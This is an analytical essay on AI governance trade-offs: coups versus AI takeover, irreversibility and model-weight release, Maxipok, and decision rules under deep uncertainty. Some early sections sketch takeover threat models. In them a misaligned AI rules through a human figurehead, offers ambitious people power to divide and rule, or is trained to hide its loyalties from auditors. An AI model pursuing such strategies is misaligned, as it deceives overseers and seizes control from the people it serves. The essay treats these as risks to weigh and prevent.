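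Suppose that in 30 of 100 possible futures AI is misaligned and will take over, and that in the other 70 it is aligned and nobody will take over. If plotters attempt coups in ten of these futures, chosen at random, the AI will be misaligned in about three and will keep the power, which it would have seized anyway. In the other seven, the plotters win. There are still 30 AI takeovers, and seven futures that would have had no takeover are now dictatorships. Someone who looked only at the successful coups would find that no AI takeover followed any of them, even though the coups had prevented none.

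Timing could change this result. A coup can prevent an AI takeover if it happens when AI is capable and obedient enough to win power for someone, but before anyone has built the later system that would have taken over. The new ruler must also either not build that system or build it more safely than the competing developers would have.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that a coup would do this, because reckless competition between countries would continue. Finnveden replied that a coup would only be possible once AI was very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race too. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is close. The other participant also thought that a coup would be evidence of poor alignment. Almost nobody wants a coup, and measures such as audits and better security would make one harder, so a world that hadn't taken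 such measures had probably neglected basic alignment work too. If so, many worlds that had coups would otherwise have been heading for AI takeover, but many would still be heading for it under the new ruler.

### When an AI uses a human leader as a front

The disagreement over what a coup shows led to a case that could count as either human takeover or AI takeover. A misaligned AI might find it convenient to take over the United States through a human and keep that person in office while it gathered more power. Finnveden imagined a leader who believes he is in charge after a coup, although the AI systems are almost certain to end up on top and are using him only because it helps them in international politics. Finnveden noted that the classification makes no practical difference to how much human takeover ultimately reduces the probability of AI takeover.

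The label does matter to anyone who assigns it a fixed loss. Suppose that three in ten apparent human takeovers are fronts of this kind and end as badly as any other AI takeover. The average loss from an apparent human takeover is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 rather than 0.1, and the break-even share rises from 10 to 37 per cent. Even if coups displace other outcomes in proportion, as the critic assumes, each percentage point added to the chance of an apparent human takeover raises expected loss by 0.07 points. The critic's conclusion fails once more than about 22 per cent of apparent human takeovers are fronts. The same arithmetic applies if a genuine dictator later loses control of the AI.

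One participant in the discussion also argued that misaligned AI could divide and rule by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence for itself in the process. The participant thought the conquistadors had done something similar. Rules that stop people from seizing power illegitimately would therefore also close off a route to AI takeover.

Would-be dictators might also take risks that others would not. They might train AI to hide its loyalties and deceive auditors, push one company's systems into the military, or carry out an AI adviser's plan that they did not fully understand and could not show to anyone else. Each step would give a misaligned system an opportunity to seize power, whether or not the coup succeeded, so a coup attempt can trigger an AI takeover as well as pre-empt one.

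### Concentrated power and the struggle for it

80,000 Hours considers the same question for power concentration in general, including concentration without a coup. Concentrating all power in one country would remove the danger of war between great powers and, as a merger might, ease the pressure on developers to neglect safety. Far fewer people could make biological weapons if only one actor had access to the dangerous capabilities.

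These benefits arrive only after somebody has won. Until then, the prospect of such a victory makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, which gives powerful people more reason to gamble and to act against their rivals. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, an American company automates AI research in 2029, and competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government, afraid of losing its lead, puts all American AI development under one classified council. The company's executives gradually gain control of the council through the AI systems that advise it, and fear of China keeps most people from objecting. By 2035 the United States is far ahead and the executives could dictate terms to other countries. Fear of losing the race had helped to concentrate power for years before that.

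Every attempt to win a monopoly on AI carries the danger of the struggle, including attempts that fail. Suppose that each attempt raises the chance of AI takeover by 5 percentage points while it lasts, and that one attempt in four succeeds and then lowers the chance by 10 points. On average, an attempt adds 5 points and removes 2.5, so it makes AI takeover more likely even though a secure monopoly would make it less likely.

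80,000 Hours also argues that some mixture of domestic regulation, international coordination and better alignment and control might handle the other risks without concentrating power, so the choice is not between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. The benefit of concentrating power is therefore only how much further it would reduce those risks, which is little if the alternatives work well.

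Efforts to keep power spread out can also intensify the struggle for it. People who stand to gain from concentration may organise against these efforts, so 80,000 Hours suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" rather than "power grabs". A reader of the coup report worried that leaders who took the danger seriously would put their own allies in charge of AI companies, or speed up the race with China, to make sure any coup came from their own side. Another reader replied that this is a poor strategy even for selfish people. Only one person or a small, close group can win, and allies may turn on each other, so almost everyone would do better by cooperating to make coups impossible. But leaders who overrate their own chances may disagree.

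### How dependence affects particular measures

Finnveden accepted part of the critic's point. If human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, people trying to prevent coups have to be careful about how each measure affects the risk of AI takeover. He expected that effect to vary a good deal between measures.

Audits can be worthwhile even on the critic's assumptions. With a 30 per cent chance of AI takeover and proportional displacement, preventing one point of human takeover raises expected loss by 0.2 points, because AI takes over in some of the futures where a human takeover was prevented. But an audit can also lower the chance of AI takeover directly, and it does more good than harm if it lowers that chance by more than 0.2 points for each point of human takeover it prevents. The same could be true of security against tampering, controls on what AI systems can do, and clear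 rules for how they should behave in government and military use. Openness about AI capabilities is a little less certain to help, because someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that openness would hold that company back.

Opposing a merger of the leading AI developers is a harder case, because it could keep the race between them going. If human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, blocking the merger is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points of AI takeover risk for each point of human takeover risk it removes. If the two are equally bad, the limit rises to one point. The change in AI takeover risk must include both the AI takeovers that human rule would have prevented, which blocking the merger adds back, and those that coup attempts would have triggered, which it avoids.

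The value of a measure against coups depends on what would have happened without it in the futures it changes. That depends on whether the AI was aligned before the coup, whether another country was close behind, and whether the new ruler could keep control of later systems. The value of a measure against misuse depends partly on how often an attack would lead to lasting emergency rule. Estimates of how likely each catastrophe is do not settle these questions. Two people who both put the chance of AI takeover at 30 per cent could support the same audits but disagree about the merger, because one thinks a dictator would stop the race and the other thinks a dictator would win power only where AI was already safe.

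## The value of keeping options open

People who disagree about whether a dictator would stop the AI race, or how a democracy would respond to an attack, may know more in a few years. If they can undo only one of their options, they have a reason to choose that one, even if its expected loss looks no smaller today. In the 1970s, economists studying wild land and roads worked out how strong this reason is.

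### When waiting has a value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. The owner cannot undo development, so preserving the area keeps both options open. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studies a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't dislike risk, because the average leaves out the chance to decide differently after learning more.

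Economists use the term quasi-option value, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the delay will bring new information, the decision-maker can act on that information, and one of the options closes off the others.

Even then, waiting may not be worthwhile. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Bernanke applied the idea to business and concluded that a firm should invest once the cost of delay exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting.

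The early proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount developed. When the choice is a matter of degree, such as how many people should have access to a model, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

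### A release that nobody can take back

Suppose a developer could release a model's weights today. Release gains 10 units of benefit if the model is safe and loses 30 if it is not. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe, so the expected value of releasing now is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

The developer could instead spend a year on tests that would show whether the model was safe. The delay would reduce the benefit of releasing a safe model by 3 units, to 7. The developer would then release the model if it was safe and keep it closed if it was dangerous, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6. A developer who compared releasing today (worth 2) only with never releasing (worth 0) would release too soon.

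All of this advantage comes from what the developer learns from the tests. If they revealed nothing, the developer would face the same risk a year later for a smaller benefit, and releasing the model would have an expected value of 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 30 = −0.4. Never releasing it would be better, so waiting would be worth nothing.

Real tests miss some dangers. If a dangerous model passes with probability *q*, and safe models always pass, waiting is worth 5.6 − 6*q*. This is better than immediate release if the tests catch more than 40 per cent of dangerous models. The same formula applies if the test is perfect but the developer gives in to commercial pressure and releases a dangerous model anyway with probability *q*, so even a perfect test is no use if the developer will ignore the result.

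The result also depends on the release being permanent. A company that kept the weights closed might be able to switch off a dangerous model after losing only 5 units. Launching at once would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so the company shouldn't wait.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI may arrive only through use, because outsiders try things that a developer's testers did not think of. If only release could show whether a model was safe, the developer would learn nothing about its safety by waiting a year, but might learn a good deal from a limited release that it could still withdraw.

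### Permanent losses on both sides

The example has so far assumed that the year of testing does no harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the people who hold the model during the delay use it to entrench themselves, causing a loss of 50. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 5.6 − 0.1 × 50 = 0.04, and releasing now is better. The break-even probability of entrenchment is about 6.5 per cent. If entrenchment caused a loss of only 30, the same as a dangerous release, the two options would be almost equal at a probability of 10 per cent.

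Irreversibility can therefore break a tie only when one option is much harder to reverse than the other. Nobody can recall open weights, whereas a restriction on them looks temporary, and the US government lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models within weeks. But a restriction stays temporary only while somebody outside the favoured group has the power to end it, so the terms of the delay matter. If independent auditors and rival companies could use the model during the year of testing, and this cut the chance of entrenchment to 2 per cent, waiting would be worth about 4.5 and would again be the better choice. A legal expiry date might also help.

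The same difficulty arises in environmental law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only forward, so someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back.

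Sunstein finds two useful meanings of irreversibility. One is option value, which justifies paying a premium for flexibility when regulators are unsure how large or how likely a loss is. The other is that some losses are different in kind, so no amount of another good makes up for them. Option value fits climate change best, and the second meaning fits the extinction of a species. The second meaning does not imply that the lost thing is infinitely valuable or settle how much to spend on saving it. If a small group used AI to take away people's self-government, those people could claim a loss of this second kind even if the new rulers made them richer.

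Keeping options open can also require early action. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and thinks the latter may suit climate change better because some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. In AI policy, the two approaches can lead to opposite measures, and supporters of either can cite the Rio Declaration. Someone who fears that open weights will be used to create a pandemic wants developers to delay releasing them until they know more, while someone who fears that a few companies will soon be too strong for any government to restrain wants to spread access before the evidence is conclusive.

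*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) warns that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precautionary principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. A regulator can do this with a forest by forbidding anyone to cut it down. A ban on releasing a model freezes much less, because the developer can keep using the model internally and building its successors.

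Defenders of precaution reply that its critics exaggerate how often both choices are dangerous. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution-Bashing* argues that replacing offshore oil drilling with nuclear power would bring other risks, but replacing some of it by saving energy would bring no significant ones. AI policy also has low-risk options, such as screening DNA orders. Where such an option is enough, nobody has to decide which permanent loss is worse.

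### Tiebreaker, weight or absolute priority

People who say that irreversibility matters may mean very different things, as the release example shows. With the 10 per cent chance of entrenchment, releasing now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0.04. Releasing carries a 20 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 30, while waiting carries a 10 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 50.

- As a tiebreaker, irreversibility decides only between options of about equal expected value. Releasing now is clearly ahead, so the developer releases.
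- As a weight, it makes permanent losses count for more than other gains and losses. The developer still releases unless they count about three times as much.
- As an absolute priority, it requires the lowest possible chance of a permanent catastrophe, whatever else is at stake. The developer waits, because 10 per cent is lower than 20. The rule ignores the fact that the less likely catastrophe is also the worse one.

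Giving extra weight to flexibility can count the same benefit twice. The figure of 5.6 for waiting already includes the benefit of deciding later. Likewise, an estimate of how bad a dictatorship would be should already reflect how long it would last. Extra weight makes more sense as a shortcut when nobody has worked out what could be learned by waiting.

If keeping options open is only a tiebreaker, it cannot justify a large sacrifice. It may still decide many real cases, because estimates of AI risks are so rough that the estimated difference between two policies is often smaller than the likely error.

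### Bostrom's case for absolute priority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for giving priority to existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or another drastic and permanent loss. In 2003 Bostrom argued that people who want to maximise total welfare should care far more about reducing this risk than about faster progress. If a good future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its value. Cutting the chance of losing that future by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years. Bostrom has also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

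When remedies conflict, the choice under Maxipok depends heavily on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a policy makes AI takeover one percentage point less likely and a lasting dictatorship five points more likely. If the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, Maxipok implies rejecting the policy. If the dictatorship would preserve half the future's value and so falls short of the definition, Maxipok implies adopting the policy, even if it made dictatorship fifty points more likely. With the original figures, an expected-loss calculation implies rejecting the policy, because it removes 1 point of expected loss from takeover and adds 2.5 from dictatorship.

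William MacAskill and Guive Assadi attack Maxipok on these grounds in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5 per cent. Their formula separates the two effects of an action:

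change in value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the action. Creating the world government adds 0.01 × 1 in value from survival and subtracts 1 × 0.05 because the future is worse, for a net loss of 0.04. A follower of Maxipok would still choose it. The government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent.

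Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any civilisation good enough to survive will eventually discover the best way to live. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another argument is that value has a ceiling that most surviving civilisations would approach. But suffering seems to have no matching limit, so futures could still differ enormously in how bad they were. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about a further possibility, that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost any other. Even if that is true, different groups might divide the universe's resources between them, and the future's value would then depend on how much went to groups that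 used their share well.

They also think that events other than existential catastrophes can have permanent effects, and that some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check later versions against the original, so its aims might never drift. Lock-in could also begin with something that looked temporary. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI before those ran out. A test of reversibility that covered only the first ten years would miss this danger.

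In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, MacAskill presented work on improving the future as a complement to avoiding catastrophe. The 2026 paper goes further and proposes that people concerned with the long term should work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth.

Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, defended the rule. One argued that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and that critics should ask how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. The same reader suggested that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave it less than a tenth as good, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another thought Maxipok easier to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would find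 it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. These replies support using Maxipok to choose which problems to work on, but they help less with a choice like the world government, where the downside of following the rule is already apparent.

A separate objection concerns the size of the future at stake. High existential risk can make reducing that risk less valuable, according to a forum *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. If every century carries a 20 per cent risk, humanity can expect about four more centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that only to five, because the later risks remain. Bostrom's enormous figures therefore require the risk to fall to a low level and stay there. That could happen if advanced AI is a danger humanity has to survive only once, but not if each later technology brings a similar danger.

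### What delay costs people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only how delaying superintelligence would affect people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In the simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. If it arrives safely and keeps death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, they have about 1,400. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so it does so for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom does not recommend launching at such odds. The calculation compares an immediate launch only with never launching, and assumes that a life of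 1,400 years is 35 times as good as one of 40.

In a second model, the world can wait while research makes AI safer. The average person has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of waiting. If research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 10 per cent. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, that takes a little over three years. If research cuts the risk by only a twentieth each year, a world that starts at 20 per cent should not wait, because the yearly chance of dying would be greater than the yearly reduction in risk.

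The best wait is much longer if the goal is humanity's long-term survival. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching against the danger that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation first. If that second danger is 0.1 per cent a year, and research again cuts a 20 per cent AI risk by a fifth each year, the best wait is about 17 years, by which time the AI risk is below half a per cent. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

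People who agree on how dangerous AI is can thus favour a wait of three years or one of 17, depending on whose interests they count. In his opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left the analysis of existential risk for later. Critics still object to the paper's likely influence. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that it is worth knowing what that part implies.

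The paper's more detailed models are closer to the economists' reasoning about options. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to pause at that point, often for months or a few years. When the model includes safety tests, the best plan has no fixed launch date. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it fails. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

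A pause can also create permanent dangers. If a government exempts national security work, AI development may move into the military, with less outside scrutiny and a greater risk of a coup. An international ban might avoid that, but the apparatus needed to enforce it could drift towards global totalitarianism, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause alone and use its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Until then, however, the developer alone would hold the most capable system, as in the release example. A short lead limits that danger but gives the developer less time to learn. Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months.

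## Decision rules for when probabilities are not agreed

How long a developer should test a model before release depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous, and decision-makers may never agree on that probability. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model of how events unfold. Several decision rules don't require agreed probabilities, but they still need a list of possible states of the world and an estimate of how bad each policy would be in each state.

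*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes several depths of uncertainty. An insurer faces a mild kind, because it knows roughly how many houses will burn down but not which ones. In harder cases, analysts can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. In the hardest, they cannot list all the outcomes. Disputes about AI involve both harder kinds. There have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, people disagree about whether a dictator would stop the AI race, and some dangers may not have occurred to anyone.

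### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose a government must choose between three policies: merging frontier AI development into one central project, encouraging wide distribution of strong models, or introducing staged licensing, under which developers offer a model to larger and larger groups as it passes a series of tests. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Alignment is hard | Attacks are easy | Power-holders abuse control | Largest loss |
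|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | 30 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Wide distribution | 70 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| Staged licensing | 45 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed, compares worst cases. The government finds the largest loss that each policy could bring and chooses the policy for which that loss is smallest, here staged licensing. (The name comes from maximising the minimum payoff.)

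Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each policy with the best one available in the same state. The government finds the lowest loss in each column (30, 10 and 10) and subtracts it from every loss in that column to get the regrets. It then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Alignment is hard | Attacks are easy | Power-holders abuse control | Largest regret |
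|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central project | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wide distribution | 40 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Staged licensing | 15 | 30 | 35 | 35 |

Staged licensing again ranks first because it is at most 35 units worse than the best policy in each of the three states, though it is not the best in any of them.

The two rules disagree if we add a fourth state, a world war that causes a loss of 97 under a central project, 96 under wide distribution and 98 under licensing. Maximin now favours wide distribution, because its loss is one or two units smaller in a disaster that no policy prevents. Minimax regret still favours licensing, since the regrets in the new state are only 1, 0 and 2. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main reason why planners prefer minimax regret. They also compared the rules on random problems with three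 options and two equally likely states, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret (0.329) than under maximin (0.343). Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that the axioms usually given for maximin would allow a decision-maker to ignore a state like the war, in which every outcome is worse than any outcome in the other states.

Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagines someone with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it costs 1 unit. Using it loses 10 units if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. Someone who follows maximin throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is sound, because a small chance of injury remains. Minimax regret also counts the loss from throwing away a sound ladder, so a good enough test can change the decision. A developer who followed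 maximin might likewise learn nothing useful from testing a model.

### Who chooses the states

The choice among the three policies in the table depends heavily on the states and losses used. If an agency responsible for misalignment and terrorism left out the state in which power-holders abuse control, the central project would have the lowest loss in both remaining states, and every sensible rule would select it. Changing a single loss can have as large an effect. If officials could abuse the licensing system so badly that its loss in the third state was 85 rather than 45, its largest regret would be 75, and both rules would select wide distribution.

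Britain's electricity system operator, National Grid, faced this problem in 2015, when it used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered five main scenarios and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable power. It calculated the cost of each option as £49,000 for every megawatt of capacity plus £17,000 for every megawatt-hour of demand that the system was expected to leave unmet. National Grid recommended 47.8 gigawatts.

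Anderson and Zachary repeated the calculation with only the two most extreme of the 19 scenarios and got the same answer. The other 17 could have changed in any way without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. They prove that at most two scenarios determine the result when planners choose a single quantity and the cost curves have a fairly ordinary shape. National Grid tested its 2017 recommendation more thoroughly and found that it held up, but in 2021 a government-appointed panel was still worried that the two decisive scenarios might be too extreme.

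Planners who use minimax regret avoid arguing about probabilities but must argue about which extreme scenarios to include. In AI policy, the decisive scenarios might be the worst believable AI takeover and the worst believable dictatorship, and whoever wrote them would have a lot of influence over the result. As a partial remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners could agree that an extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it exaggerates, without putting a number on either. More of the scenarios would then affect the result.

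### A version for people who disagree

Savage also adapted minimax regret to groups whose members have the same values but disagree about probabilities. For each option, every member calculates the difference between its expected loss and that of the option they think best. The group then picks the option whose largest difference across members is smallest.

Suppose one minister assigns an 80 per cent chance to alignment being hard and 10 per cent to each of the other two states in the table. A second minister assigns 80 per cent to power-holders abusing control and 10 per cent to each of the others. The first prefers a central project and expects licensing to be 10.5 units worse. The second prefers wide distribution and expects licensing to be 21.5 units worse. If either minister's preferred option were chosen, the other would expect a bigger sacrifice, of 31 or 53 units, so the rule selects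 licensing.

Evidence can make such compromises much easier, even if nobody changes their mind. In Savage's example, Peter and Paul must place a joint bet on whether a majority of voters supported a proposal. Peter is certain that 55 per cent supported it, and Paul is certain that 55 per cent opposed it. If they agree beforehand to bet on whichever side wins a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each thinks the chance of losing is only about 0.0008. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a model is safe might agree on a test and on what to do about each result.

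Savage saw several weaknesses in the group rule. An opinion counts equally whether one member holds it or nearly all do, and members can gain influence by lying about their beliefs. After the sample is counted, Peter or Paul will probably want to back out. AI companies and governments would be similarly tempted after an unwelcome test result, so an agreement of this kind needs some way to enforce it.

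### The objection from added options

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the others. Take two options, X and Y, and two states:

| Option | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| Y | 40 | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Z | 90 | 5 | – | 80 |

Without Z, the rule selects X. Adding Z makes it select Y, even though X and Y are unchanged and Z is the worst of the three by this measure. The selection changes because Z is the best option in state 2, which raises the regret of choosing X there from 25 to 45. Maximin selects Y in both cases, so the objection does not apply to it.

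The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this problem in 1954. Savage compares the rule to a customer who wants chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and orders duck. The problem is more serious when interested parties propose the options. Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitably designed decoy can make any option win, provided that option performs best in at least one state. A company that wanted the government to choose Y could therefore propose Z only to make Y win, with no hope that the government would accept Z.

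Savage replied that minimax regret is only a rule of thumb, for use when nobody can say which option is best. He also thought the reversal was natural when a group is choosing. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose was also available. But he later lost confidence in minimax rules, and in a preface written in 1971 he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

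The economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). He sees no value in ignoring unchosen options for its own sake, and points out that when the rule selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. The objection is also limited, because *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds a version of the rule on a weaker condition, under which adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state cannot reverse the ranking of the others. Officials who suspect a decoy should therefore look closely at any proposal that does extremely well in one state and badly elsewhere, and ask whether anyone could carry it out.

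Adding a decoy to the three-policy table could not make minimax regret rank a central project or wide distribution above licensing, provided that losses cannot fall below zero. Even if the new policy had zero loss in every state, the largest regret from licensing would rise only to 45, while the largest regrets from the other two would still be at least 80 and 70. The new policy itself might rank first.

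A regret rule can fully avoid the objection only by bringing probabilities back. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a rule ranks three or more options by a smooth combination of their regrets, and adding options never reverses its rankings, then it gives the same results as minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

### Robust satisficing

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances, rather than looking for the best one. The decision-maker sets a standard for an acceptable outcome and checks whether each option meets it in each state. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends this approach when trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive.

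If the government in the example can accept losses of up to 50, licensing passes in all three states, a central project in two and wide distribution in one. If it can accept losses of only up to 44, licensing passes in just one state and the central project ranks first with two. The government would have to defend its choice of limit as carefully as it would defend a probability.

Another problem with counting states is that splitting one state into several can change the result. Suppose the government divides abuse of control into abuse by companies, by officials and by the army, all with the same losses. With a limit of 44, wide distribution now passes in three states out of five and wins, although nobody has learned anything new about the world. Maximin and minimax regret do not have this problem, because repeating a state does not change the largest loss or regret.

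### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way of applying these ideas with computers. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Older methods of scenario planning used two or three stories about the future, but a computer can try thousands. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out the method as a cycle:

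1. The people involved list their goals, the policies they are considering and the things they are unsure of, and analysts connect these in a computer model.
2. The analysts run each policy through a large number of possible futures.
3. They use statistics and graphics to find the conditions in which a policy fails.
4. Decision-makers compare the trade-offs, change the policy to deal with its failures, and repeat the cycle until they settle on something robust.

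Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example, a 2000 study by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should reduce greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, or both. Robalino and Lempert simulated a population of people and firms whose choices about energy affected the economy and one another's later choices. Some inputs, such as the level of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, were well known, but others had only a plausible range. For instance, the figure for how strongly energy costs affect economic growth could be between 0 and 0.1.

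There were too many combinations to test them all, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent the rest. The researchers then varied the five inputs that mattered most and calculated each policy's regret in every resulting future. The combined policy could do better than a tax alone if people differed in their preferences and either new technologies became cheaper as more people adopted them or people learned about technologies by using them. The method's final step is to search for counterexamples among the combinations left out at the start.

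Governments have used the method on a larger scale. In a 2012 study of the Colorado River, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested water plans in 23,508 futures. They found that the existing system could fail its southern users if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. They then designed plans in which simulated managers would start the next project on a list if reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set values. The list included conservation, water recycling and desalination.

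The first step in a similar study of staged licensing would be to find futures in which the policy fails. Perhaps it does badly mainly when one minister controls the licences and no comparable model is available from abroad. The government could then give the decision to an independent board and test the revised policy in the same futures. It would learn what to change and what to watch for, which would be more useful than a verdict on licensing in general.

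Few researchers have applied the full method to AI policy. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators face deep uncertainty and should be able to act early, respond quickly to change, and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems, but it does not test particular policies across many futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's method. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to using such a method, simulating an organisation that must decide how much authority to give an AI system whose performance may be poor, erratic, improving or reliable. The proposed policy reduced the AI's authority when its behaviour got worse and restored it as the evidence improved. However, the policy works by updating probabilities, and the study is about decisions inside an organisation rather than a choice between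 large risks to society.

The main obstacle is probably that nobody can check a computer model of an AI-assisted coup the way engineers can check a model of a river against a century of measurements. Running the model thousands of times would show how the result depends on its assumptions, but would not reveal a cause of coups that the modellers had left out.

### Whether these rules really avoid probabilities

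Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing as a rule for long-term policy and find it promising but in need of revision. They worry that it implicitly relies on probabilities. To say that a policy succeeds in "most" futures, an analyst must decide how much weight each future gets, and weighting them equally seems very close to treating them as equally likely. The earlier example of dividing one state into three has this flaw.

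A defender can apply the rule to sets of probabilities instead of futures. The analyst lists all the sets that the evidence allows and prefers the policy whose expected result is acceptable under the largest share of them. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that weighting these sets need not amount to assigning probabilities. Only one future will happen, but no single set of probabilities is correct if the evidence is too vague to support any exact figures. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

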